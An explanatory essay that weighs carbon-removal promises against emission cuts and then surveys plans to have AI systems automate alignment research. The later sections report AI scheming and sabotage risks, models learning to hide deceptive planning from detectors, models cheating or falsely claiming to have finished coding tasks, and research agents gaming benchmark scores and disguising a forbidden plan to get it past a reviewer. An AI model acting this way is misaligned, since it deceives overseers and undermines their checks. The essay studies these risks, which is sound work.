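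Governments also fall well short of their targets for both removal and emission cuts. The European Commission found in 2023 that "very few Member States show a concrete pathway" to their national targets for removal by land and forests. This counts against the simplest version of mitigation deterrence, in which a government works out how much removal it will have and cuts emissions by that much less. A government that was deliberately replacing cuts with removal would also be preparing the removal. The finding is consistent with imagined offsets, which require no preparation. It is also consistent with governments neglecting all their distant targets for reasons unrelated to removal.

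Stuart-Smith and colleagues say that removal has a "mitigation deterrence" effect in modelled pathways, citing a 2023 review by Carton and colleagues, *Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?* A modeller can run the same scenario with and without removal, but nobody can make that comparison for governments.

### Other reasons to wait

Governments do not need a promise of removal to postpone emission cuts. Lackner and colleagues, for example, blamed free riding.

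Voters are another obstacle to emission cuts, for reasons unrelated to carbon removal. According to *Limiting support for environmental policies*, perceived unfairness limits support for such policies more than cost or ineffectiveness does. Earlier research described in the paper found that support for carbon taxes was strongest when governments used the money to lower income taxes, paid it back to people, or spent it on projects to cut emissions.

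Companies that sell fossil fuels, and the governments that depend on them, also benefit from waiting. Buck considers these ties to fossil fuels the main obstacle to cuts, and they may also be one way that expected removal causes delay. A company that wants to keep a coal plant open can point to future removal, just as companies earlier said they would fit carbon capture later. The promise helps justify a delay the company wanted anyway, and how much delay it adds depends on whether another argument would have worked as well. A minister who could not mention BECCS could still talk about jobs, energy bills or other countries' emissions.

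Even if one of these forces causes most of the delay, promises of removal could still add to it. Stopping the promises would then shorten the delay only a little, but even a tenth of the delay could account for a great deal of CO2.

There is clear evidence that governments plan on future removal, often without saying how much, and that removal replaces cuts in models and in at least one government's published alternatives. The experiments suggest that telling people about removal has little effect on public support for cuts. Nobody has shown whether emissions are higher today because of promised removal.

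Expected removal seems likely to have had some effect on national targets, because a country that can subtract removal needs smaller emission cuts to reach the same net-zero target. Its effect on actual emissions could be anywhere from trivial to large, since many governments are not meeting even the targets that allow for removal.

### How someone could find out

A useful study would examine a government whose expected removal changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to its politics. Finland may be such a case. Its officials had expected land and forests to absorb 22.7 million tonnes a year in 2035. In the country's final 2024 plan, they reduced this to 2.8 million tonnes, largely because they had improved their measurement methods, including how they counted emissions from drained peatland.

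If Finland had cut emissions less because it expected its forests to remove carbon, the drop in expected removal should lead it to adopt additional cuts. A researcher could track its new policies for several years and compare them with those of similar countries whose forest estimates had not changed. Extra cuts of about 20 million tonnes a year by 2035 would suggest that expected removal had displaced cuts almost one for one. If the government instead weakened its target or bought credits from abroad, expected removal would not have displaced cuts that it was prepared to make.

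One country would not prove much, but forests and soils in France and Germany have also absorbed less than planned. EU countries report to the European Commission under common rules and revise their estimates at different times, so a researcher could compare many such revisions. The main weakness is that this would test only responses to forest estimates, and governments may respond differently to a technology such as direct air capture, which can look unlimited until someone tries to build it. Losing expected removal may also affect policy differently from gaining it, since a government might relax its cuts when removal is promised but refuse to tighten them when the promise fails.

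Researchers could test the effect of promised removal by giving civil servants or local councillors one of two briefings on the same climate target, one with removal in its scenarios and one without, and asking them to recommend emission cuts for 2035. With 200 officials in each group, they could detect differences about as small as the 2017 experiment could. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,600 in each group, so the study would have to cover many countries. The officials' recommendations would have no consequences, though they would be closer to real decisions than voters' survey answers.

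Government records could show whether expected carbon removal led governments to accept weaker emission cuts. A historian would look for papers in which officials proposed a cut, a minister or department argued that later removal made it unnecessary, and the final target was weaker. Several such cases would be good evidence that expected removal influenced policy, especially if those who made the argument had no other objection to the cut. Britain normally releases government papers after about 20 years, so those from the Paris negotiations should become available around 2036.

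## How much removal has arrived, and how much a plan should assume

The scenarios depend on carbon removal happening, whether or not the promise of it slowed emission cuts. The most complete public count of how much people remove is *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, an assessment by an international group of researchers. Its third edition (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or 5% of gross emissions. The scenarios that Gidden and colleagues compiled appear as a chapter in the same assessment.

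Almost all of this is conventional removal. *Current levels of CDR*, another chapter (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), estimates that new and restored forests took up an average of 2,200 million tonnes a year between 2014 and 2023, with model estimates ranging from 1,800 to 2,600 million. The figure has hardly changed since the mid-2010s. Novel methods removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, about a thousandth as much. Biochar accounted for 1.46 million tonnes of that, BECCS for 0.51 million, and direct air capture for about 1,500 tonnes.

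Even the 2.04 million tonnes overstates removal in 2025. Two-thirds of the biochar came from wood, so the trees had taken up the carbon in earlier years. Novel methods took only 1.07 million tonnes out of the air in 2025 itself. The count also leaves out emissions from building and supplying the plants. Studies that include these emissions estimate that direct air capture's net removal is 23% to 90% of the CO2 captured. All three BECCS plants operating in 2025 were American ethanol plants, and one study that counted emissions from the whole ethanol business, including the land for the crops, found 1.68 tonnes emitted for every tonne captured.

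Even the low end of the range Fuss and colleagues found for BECCS in 2050 is about 4,000 times what BECCS removed in 2025.

### Pledges against scenarios

Countries' climate plans include much less carbon removal than the scenarios do. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) compares the most ambitious version of each country's pledge with the median of the scenarios in which every country cuts emissions as fast as it can from now on.

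| Billion tonnes of CO2 removed per year | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries' pledges | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Scenario median | 2.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Gap, from unrounded figures | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Novel removal in the scenarios | 0.07 | 0.36 | 3.5 |

Carbon removal is now 2.2 billion tonnes. By 2050, the scenarios add 6.6 billion tonnes to that and the pledges add 1.4 billion, about a fifth as much. The gap between the two in 2050 grew by about 0.7 billion tonnes when the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, because Lamb and colleagues no longer count its net-zero target.

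They chose their comparison to show the smallest plausible gap. In those scenarios, gross emissions fall by 38% between 2025 and 2035. If emissions fall more slowly, the gap widens. The pledges may also deliver less removal than they promise. Most rely on forests, and few governments have credible plans for expanding removal.

The pledges are also hard to interpret, since countries promise net emissions and Lamb and colleagues have to infer how much of the promise is removal. Indonesia's 2025 climate plan uses a baseline of 221 million tonnes of land-use emissions in 2019, but the inventory the country submitted less than a year earlier puts them at 819 million. The difference of almost 600 million tonnes is twice the global gap for 2030, so the estimate of that gap could easily be off by as much as the gap itself. The 2050 gap is too large for errors of this kind to close.

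Novel removal grew by 36% a year between 2020 and 2025. At that pace it would reach about 9.5 million tonnes in 2030. Reaching the 70 million in the scenarios would require it to double every year. The scenarios' figure for 2050 is still possible, but it would take very fast growth for decades. If novel removal reached only 8.4 million tonnes in 2030, growth of 35% a year would bring it to 3.5 billion by 2050. Edwards and colleagues say it needs to grow at a rate between those of solar panels and electric vehicles, the fastest-growing climate technologies so far.

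### The cost of a ten-year delay

Lamb and colleagues also worked out what happens if governments carry out their present pledges until 2035 and only then cut emissions as fast as they can. The figures are medians across models, so the parts do not add up exactly to the totals.

| | Fastest cuts from now | Fastest cuts after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Total removal, 2023–2100 | 841 billion tonnes | 1,005 billion tonnes |
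| Conventional removal | 405 billion tonnes | 398 billion tonnes |
| Novel removal | 380 billion tonnes | 577 billion tonnes |
| Time above 1.5°C | 55 years | 68 years |

The delay requires another 164 billion tonnes of removal, nearly four years of emissions at the 2026 rate. Conventional removal can't supply any of it because land is limited, so novel removal has to be 50% larger. At $100 a tonne, which would be cheap for most novel methods today, the extra removal would cost about $16 trillion.

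People would also live above 1.5°C for 13 more years. In Gidden and colleagues' figures, the median amount of CO2 that companies have to bury by 2100 also rises, from 376 to 603 billion tonnes. So the ten years would add most to the kind of removal with the shortest record.

### What earlier forecasts of removal were worth

The first edition of the assessment used company announcements to project that novel removal would grow from 1 million tonnes in 2022 to more than 11 million in 2025, but removal that year reached only 2 million. According to Smith and colleagues, a major reason for the shortfall was the Summit Carbon Solutions project in the American Midwest, which was meant to collect CO2 from 30 ethanol plants and pipe it to North Dakota. Local opposition has stopped construction of the pipeline until 2028.

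Plants that did open have also disappointed. In October 2024 the largest BECCS plant, in Illinois, paused injection for 11 months after fluid moved in the rock where it stores CO2. The second edition of the assessment credited Orca, a direct air capture plant that the Swiss company Climeworks runs in Iceland, with 4,000 tonnes for 2023, its full capacity. Registry data later showed that it had captured far less. Smith and colleagues say that direct air capture has grown 18-fold since 2023, to 1,500 tonnes, which implies only about 80 tonnes that year. The second edition had treated capacity as removal, a smaller version of the modellers' mistake.

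Companies say they will remove 42 million tonnes a year by 2030. Smith and colleagues counted only plants that are operating or under construction and found 8.4 million, of which BECCS would provide 4.8 million. Only 20% of projected capacity has been delivered in recent years. If a fifth of the planned increase arrives, novel removal will be a little over 3 million tonnes in 2030.

### Buyers and public money in 2026

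Hardly anyone has to pay for novel removal, so its growth depends on voluntary buyers and subsidies. These buyers are mainly companies that buy credits, each certifying that a tonne of CO2 was removed, to set against their own emissions. Microsoft has bought 82% of the credits for novel removal.

Microsoft bought 8.55 million tonnes of removal credits of all kinds in the year to mid-July, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Cuts Purchases Of Carbon Removals By 80% Amid AI Push* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Total sales were 18 million tonnes, on course to fall 66% below 2025. Microsoft was still the largest buyer, with almost half of the total. The company described the change as an adjustment of pace, "not a change in ambition".

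Other buyers have made smaller commitments. In June 2026, Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledged almost $1 billion for future removal credits (Hale 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). In Europe, 24 companies have signed or planned agreements worth more than €120 million for over 390,000 tonnes from 13 projects (The Brussels Times, *€120m pledged for carbon removal in EU-backed private sector push*). That is about €300 a tonne, and the full cost is higher because some of the projects also receive public grants. If removal still cost €300 a tonne in 2050, the 3.5 billion tonnes in the scenarios would cost about €1 trillion a year.

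Some plants have begun to deliver carbon removal. In June 2026 the Canadian company Deep Sky became the first in North America to deliver verified credits from direct air capture, which went to Microsoft and Royal Bank of Canada (Stephenson, 2026, *Canadian company delivers North America’s first direct air capture carbon credits*).

Public money is as concentrated as private money. The United States, Sweden and Denmark account for 85% of announced government funding for pilot plants, and Edwards and colleagues say that the dismantling of American climate policy is undermining confidence in the whole field. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland are considering how to include novel removal in their climate regulations, which would legally require some buyers to purchase it. *Demonstration and upscaling* (Nemet, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also describes steady development in many areas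 alongside recent reversals in policy support and company targets. Governments cannot yet safely base their emissions targets on an industry that can lose most of its demand when one customer changes its budget.

### Cutting emissions when removal may fail

The scenarios treat removal as certain, but the record gives good reason to treat it as uncertain. In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) built this uncertainty into TIAM-Grantham, an integrated assessment model at Imperial College London, to see how the cheapest pathway changes. They used two carbon budgets for 2018–2100: 800 billion tonnes, which gives a 66% chance of staying within about 1.75°C, and 1,170 billion tonnes, which gives the same chance of staying within 2°C. They left out 1.5°C because they needed scenarios without removal for comparison, and 1.5°C is very hard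 to reach without any.

Grant and colleagues began with the usual kind of scenario, in which the modeller knows in advance whether removal will be available. In the 1.75°C scenarios, CO2 emissions in 2030 were 28.6 billion tonnes with removal and 12.1 billion without it. The pathway without removal cost about 3% of GDP over the century, peaking at 5–6% in the mid-2030s, compared with 1% for the pathway with removal. They warn that the higher cost could fall hardest on poorer households.

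Next they made removal uncertain, using a method called stochastic optimisation. In these runs, removal either becomes available after 2030, with some probability, or never does. The result is unknown before 2030, so the model produces a single pathway for the 2020s and a separate one for each result from 2030. It minimises the average cost, weighted by the probability of each result, while staying within the carbon budget in both cases.

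If removal had a 20% chance of failing, emissions in 2030 had to be 3 to 17 billion tonnes lower than if it were certain to work. These cuts had to be made before anyone knew whether it would. The largest difference was for 1.75°C, where emissions had to fall to about 12 billion tonnes, practically the same as in the scenario with no removal at all.

This happens because the target is fixed. If the world emits 28.6 billion tonnes in 2030 and removal then fails, no pathway in the model stays within 800 billion tonnes. Even a small chance of failure therefore rules out the slow pathway, however much money it would probably save. The effect is smaller at 2°C because the carbon budget is larger, so the target can still be met after a failure, though at a higher cost.

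A real government can miss its target, and a slight miss is better than a large one. So the 17 billion tonnes show what it would take to guarantee 1.75°C, which most governments have never tried to do. The runs also allow only complete success or complete failure, whereas some removal is likely to arrive. With or without these simplifications, leaving out the chance of failure makes the calculated cuts too small.

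Grant and colleagues then ran scenarios in which governments act on an expectation that may turn out wrong. These are the results for 1.75°C.

| What governments expect in the 2020s | What happens | What they do next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | It fails | Expect it again every decade | Over 400 billion tonnes above the budget, and about 0.3°C too warm |
| Removal | It fails | Cut as fast as possible from 2030 | No pathway meets the target |
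| No removal | It works | Slow down their cuts | Target met, with fossil fuel use level for 40 years |
| No removal | It works | Keep cutting and add removal | About 1.2°C in 2100 |

In the last case, removal takes out 825 billion tonnes on top of the cuts, and the pathway costs only 20% more than the one without removal. This option exists only if governments cut emissions early. The 2020s are mostly over and emissions are far above even the slow pathway, so the numbers for 2030 are out of date. Events now seem much closer to the first row than they did in 2021.

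### Planning first and learning later

Bindl, Edwards and Cui (2025), in *Risks of relying on uncertain carbon dioxide removal in climate policy*, did a similar study with GCAM, another integrated assessment model, and looked at more of the consequences. In the study, governments first plan for either high or low levels of removal. Later they learn how much removal is possible, and they may or may not change course. These combinations gave six scenarios.

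Planning for high removal under a 2°C target left fossil fuels almost untouched until the middle of the century. If large-scale removal then proved impossible, the world had to change its energy system quickly, which increased stranded assets (power stations and other equipment that owners must close before they have paid for themselves) by 38%. If governments did not change course, warming reached 2.4°C in 2100, according to *Emerging carbon dioxide removal strategies can help combat climate change*, a summary from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's La Follette School of Public Affairs.

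In the best scenario, governments planned for low removal, found that much more was possible, and used it in addition to their emissions cuts. Warming in 2100 was 1.5°C, and the use of fossil fuels for electricity fell 81% by 2050.

Only part of the 0.9°C difference between these two futures comes from the plan, because removal also works in one and fails in the other. A fair test compares plans under the same removal outcome. If removal fails, planning for low levels of removal avoids the rush and much of the stranded equipment. If removal works, a government that planned for low levels has paid for cuts it could have done without, but it gets a cooler climate. Whether the plan is worth it depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad each mistake would be, as a much simpler calculation can show.

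### A worked example

Suppose a government can either avoid a unit of emissions now at a cost of 1 or wait. If it waits and the removal technology works, dealing with the unit later costs 0.4 in today's money. That figure comes from the prices used earlier, $50 for a cut today and $200 for removal in 2080, with a discount rate of 4.3%. If the technology fails, the unit costs D, through hurried cuts, stranded equipment or climate damage.

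If the chance of success is p, the average cost of waiting is 0.4p + D(1 − p). This is less than 1, so that waiting pays, only when

p > (D − 1) / (D − 0.4).

The chance of success has to be above 77% for D = 3, above 94% for D = 10 and above 99% for D = 100, because waiting can save at most 0.6 but can lose D − 1. At D = 10, a government risks losing 9 to save 0.6, so it needs odds of success better than 15 to 1.

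The result changes if acting now is expensive. If it costs c instead of 1, waiting is better when p is above (D − c) / (D − 0.4). This threshold falls towards zero as c rises towards D.

| Cost if the technology fails | Acting now costs 1 | Acting now costs 2 | Acting now costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 3 | 77% | 38% | Waiting always pays |
| D = 10 | 94% | 83% | 52% |
| D = 100 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

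A government can decide on each emissions cut separately and make every cut that costs less than the average cost of waiting. For D = 10 and an 80% chance of success, waiting costs 2.32 on average, so every cut that costs less than 2.32 is worth making now. A model that assumes success is certain would justify only the cuts that cost less than 0.4. It would leave out the many cuts that cost between 0.4 and 2.32, which a government facing a 20% chance of failure should make.

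This supports both sides of the argument about removal. For cheap cuts, such as replacing old coal plants with wind and solar power in many places, almost no realistic chance of success is high enough to justify waiting for removal. But for the most expensive cuts, such as eliminating the last emissions from aviation or farming, a 50% chance may be enough.

The chance of success can also be read as the expected share of promised removal that arrives, as long as each missing tonne does the same harm. Novel removal in 2025 was about a fifth of what companies' announcements had suggested. At an expected share of 20%, a government should wait only if failure would cost less than 1.15 times as much as acting now. A three-year forecast based on company announcements is a poor guide to 2050, but anyone who plans on a much higher share should be able to explain what has changed.

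### What the example leaves out

Most of the omissions strengthen the case for acting early, though some weaken it:

- Even if removal works, the extra CO2 does damage while it is in the air. Counting this raises the 0.4. At 0.7, the threshold for D = 10 goes from 94% to 97%.
- The calculation uses average costs. A government that especially wants to avoid the worst result would need a higher chance of success before waiting. Grant and colleagues also ran versions of their model with this kind of caution, and these called for still more early cuts.
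- It adds up costs to different people as if they were one person's. Shue's objection is that one generation receives the saving of 0.6 and another pays D.
- Promising removal may weaken cuts by more than the plan intends.
- Governments learn gradually. If they find out early that removal is failing, they can still change course, which makes D smaller. That only helps if they are watching delivery, and not capacity or announcements.
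- Cuts can disappoint too. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody is sure how to decarbonise long-distance transport or heavy industry, so acting now may cost more than expected. Some cuts will also become cheaper for those who wait, as solar power did.
- The chance of success is not fixed. Governments can raise it by paying for research and early plants, and they can do this while cutting emissions. Spending on removal is then worthwhile even for a government that assumes very little of it in its targets.

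### Several claims on the same removal

The example also assumes that if the technology works, there is enough of it for everyone. But most methods could each remove only about 1 billion tonnes a year, according to the lower estimates that Edwards and colleagues consider more dependable. Shindell and Rogelj (2025), in *Preserving carbon dioxide removal to serve critical needs*, examined 81 of the cheapest pathways that exceed 1.5°C and return to it. In 78 of them, offsetting hard-to-eliminate emissions and reversing the overshoot would use up all the removal the world can sustainably provide.

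No removal would then be left to offset avoidable emissions or to serve as the hedge that Ganti and colleagues propose. *Safe scale-up of CO₂ removal is needed to tackle hard-to-abate emissions*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, advises against using removal to offset emissions that have a ready alternative.

For a government deciding whether to keep a coal plant open, p therefore has to be the chance that direct air capture works and has capacity left after aviation, farming and the overshoot have used their share, not just the chance that it works. Shindell and Rogelj's result implies that p is then close to zero, however good the technology becomes, unless it also removes the limits on land and energy.

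A plan that assumed only the 3.6 billion tonnes of removal that countries have pledged for 2050 would need another 5.2 billion tonnes a year of removal or emissions cuts, or would have to accept more warming. The scenarios with the fastest cuts still have greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 18.6 billion tonnes of CO2 in that year. Closing the gap with cuts would mean eliminating more than a quarter of those emissions, which are the hardest to eliminate in the models. Relying on removal is easiest to justify for these emissions because they are the most expensive to cut now. But a removal shortfall would also do the most harm here, because little else is left to cut.

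## The plan to have AI systems do alignment research

The best-known version of the plan came from OpenAI, which in July 2023 announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) started from the problem that people will not be able to reliably judge the answers of systems much smarter than they are. The team therefore planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence in steps. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the announcement.

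Leike said more bluntly that month, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, that by mid-2027 the team would train an AI researcher and have it figure out how to align superintelligence.

To check the AI researcher's work, OpenAI's team would use AI systems to help people evaluate difficult tasks, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether these checks caught them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if it convinced other machine learning and safety researchers.

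The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work, according to Fortune (2024). Quartz reported that other research groups at the company would take over the team's work. Fortune's sources said that the team never received the computing power it was promised. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's share was 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The team ended before anyone had built the automated researcher, so the episode is better evidence about OpenAI's commitment than about whether the idea could work.

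The idea continued after the team ended. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would match a research intern by September 2026 and that a stronger AI researcher would follow by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, and it repeated the second.

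In 2023 OpenAI wanted a system that would do alignment research. Its new, broader goal is a system that advances AI in general, which it says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The system that might solve alignment would therefore also speed up the development of the systems that need aligning. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors, and that it cannot assume safety research will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

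Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, make a narrower claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) write that AI companies may eventually let AI agents automate alignment research, and that automating work on failures people already understand may be practical soon.

### Why the work might be checkable

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the case for the plan. If AI systems come to do most of the work of making AI more capable while only people can do the work of making it safe, he argues, the safety work will probably fall behind. Long pauses would help, but he worries that the world will not manage them. Without them, alignment research would have to speed up too.

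His milestone is an AI system that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", borrowing from Leike and from the business term "minimum viable product". Building this safe researcher should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence on their own could also build the researcher first and have its help with the rest. If people cannot align a superintelligence on their own, they may still be able to build the researcher. Reaching the milestone does not mean handing everything over, because people could still review the researcher's work and step in when something looked wrong.

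All this depends on whether people can tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a test score. In "normal science", researchers can check whether an experiment was sound, a hypothesis fits the data and the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, experiments and proofs settle little, so people have to judge the ideas by thinking about them. People have a much weaker record of making clear progress in these fields.

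A lot of alignment research is normal science. For example, a team can train a model to lie under certain conditions and test whether a lie detector catches the lies. Carlsmith would automate this kind of work first, then have the AI researchers improve the methods for checking AI work. They could run many experiments on how AI systems can help people evaluate difficult work, how to interpret what happens inside a model, and whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. Better checks would make it safer to automate conceptual research.

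He adds that companies wanting AI to do biology or design better AI will spend heavily on the same problem, because they also need to know whether its work is any good. But he warns that their solutions may come too late, after AI has begun to improve very fast.

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but could plausibly fail in several ways. The AI systems might scheme (covertly pursue goals of their own) and sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Alignment is also a young field with few examples and few experts to learn from. Developers might not put in enough time, staff or computing power, and he admits he has no clever answer to this problem. Superalignment failed in this way, if the press reports are right.

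Joshua Clymer would have people do even less of the work themselves. In his 2025 essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, he argues that people need only AI researchers that are slightly more capable than themselves and that they have good reason to trust. They don't need to know how to align a superintelligence. Those researchers would build slightly more capable successors, and so on. Because each step is small, a system that behaved well in testing should keep behaving well afterwards, unless it had been pretending. People's main remaining job is to make sure the early generations are not pretending.

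Most of the difficulty may lie in that job. Suppose a developer's detector catches a model planning to deceive its overseers, and the developer trains the model until the signs disappear. The training may have stopped the planning, or it may have taught the model to hide it. A more careful developer would use the detector only to choose between training methods and never train a model directly against it, which makes this kind of error much less likely but still possible.

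Small errors can also add up along the chain. If each generation had a 5% chance of passing on a serious flaw that no later generation caught, the chance of having a sound system after ten generations would be only about 60%. Clymer answers that trustworthy researchers would look for such flaws in their successors and repair them, so the plan depends on how good they are at finding them.

### How honest research could add up to a wrong assessment

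Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong when the AI systems doing the research are trying to help and their results look good. They set aside scheming, as well as the case in which everybody knows that nobody has found a way to align the next system.

The plan involves a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Each agent works with people to align its successor and to produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next one.

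Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, weaker models trained to misbehave, and signals from inside the network, and someone has to judge what these imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks like this, which have no clear standard of success, "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus, but on others human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction.

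Scientists have often made mistakes of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and then Einstein's special relativity led them to abandon the idea. That error did little harm before later experiments exposed it. But developers who relied on an overconfident safety assessment might discover the error only after they had deployed a dangerous system.

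Training then makes an agent's errors harder to see, because it rewards work that persuades reviewers even when they misjudge it, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Human researchers want approval too, but nobody has optimised them for it so heavily. Agents also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check the file name. Later agents could rely on arguments that people cannot follow at all, and they will produce so much work that reviewers will have to hurry.

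There are early signs of such errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the worry is about harder work, where they could not.

Even if every study is correct, people can go wrong in combining them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming but share an assumption. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose reviewers start out thinking scheming is as likely as not, and each paper's results are three times as likely if the agent is honest. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and reviewers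 see a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 3,000 times higher, and ten more papers based on the same theory would not lower it.

AI agents make this worse, because copies of one model share their training data, weights and presumably many of their blind spots. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. Selecting a few key papers would make the findings easier to combine, but the conclusion would then depend on who selects them.

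Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train agents for this kind of work, neither of which is ready. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can measure whether it has without being able to check the harder task. Developers could also break a hard judgement into easier pieces, as in debate, where two AI systems argue and a person judges a single disputed point. But some pieces would still be hard to judge, and existing methods have no good way to combine them when their uncertainties are linked.

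Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often agents' errors get past reviewers, so their claim that AI research will be harder to check than human research is a prediction. They propose experiments that could test it. In one, agents would continue completed projects whose results the researchers know but the agents do not. In another, a team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many of them reviewers find.

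Bowkis and colleagues agree with Carlsmith more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want better checking methods and put hope in studying how training carries over to new tasks. They differ on how far to rely on experiments. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is ordinary science that people check fairly well. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that an experiment on a stand-in can be flawless and still leave open what its result implies about the real system. Checking also catches errors in what is written more easily than omissions. If an AI reviewer names a missing assumption, people can usually confirm it, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they have little to confirm.

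### Research with a score to improve

Chen and colleagues chose a task that avoids most of these difficulties. They gave AI agents three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each of ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to carry out harmful requests). They asked the agents to find ways to train a small model to do better on these benchmarks.

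The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method closed. The researchers averaged the scores across tests so that a method that made no gain on one test scored zero overall, whatever its other results. They rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

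The best method improved the result on the hidden test for all ten failures. It also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and it reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit that holds longer conversations with a model to provoke it into misbehaving. These gains mitigated the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the distance to a perfect score.

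Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people on seven of the failures. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues say. The researchers submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raises it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero once the check on general ability was applied, and a second try might well have fixed that. A fairer test would let the researchers revise their ideas too.

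Another result from Chen and colleagues is more relevant to whether the agents need people. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups performed about equally well. But the agents mostly refined known approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one approach from the literature.

The most ambitious test was closer to the companies' plan to have one model help align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's score on the audit, which had been an independent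 check in the main experiments.

Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% is probably a minimum, because the final judge of each suspicious case was Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, and it could have the same blind spots as the agents that cheated.

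All these figures are self-reported by a team working largely at Anthropic. Outsiders can check the main experiments because the code, tests and small models are publicly available, but they can't repeat the test on the early version of Opus 4.8.

People still made the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. They chose the ten failures, decided which tests represented them, and would have to decide what a better score means for a model in real use. The agents also need a benchmark to improve on, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the gains survive further training.

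### Engineering, and research without a score

OpenAI's claim about a "research intern" rests on internal records of how its own staff work. The company uses the term for a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the records, by mid-August 2026 agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, and the typical researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

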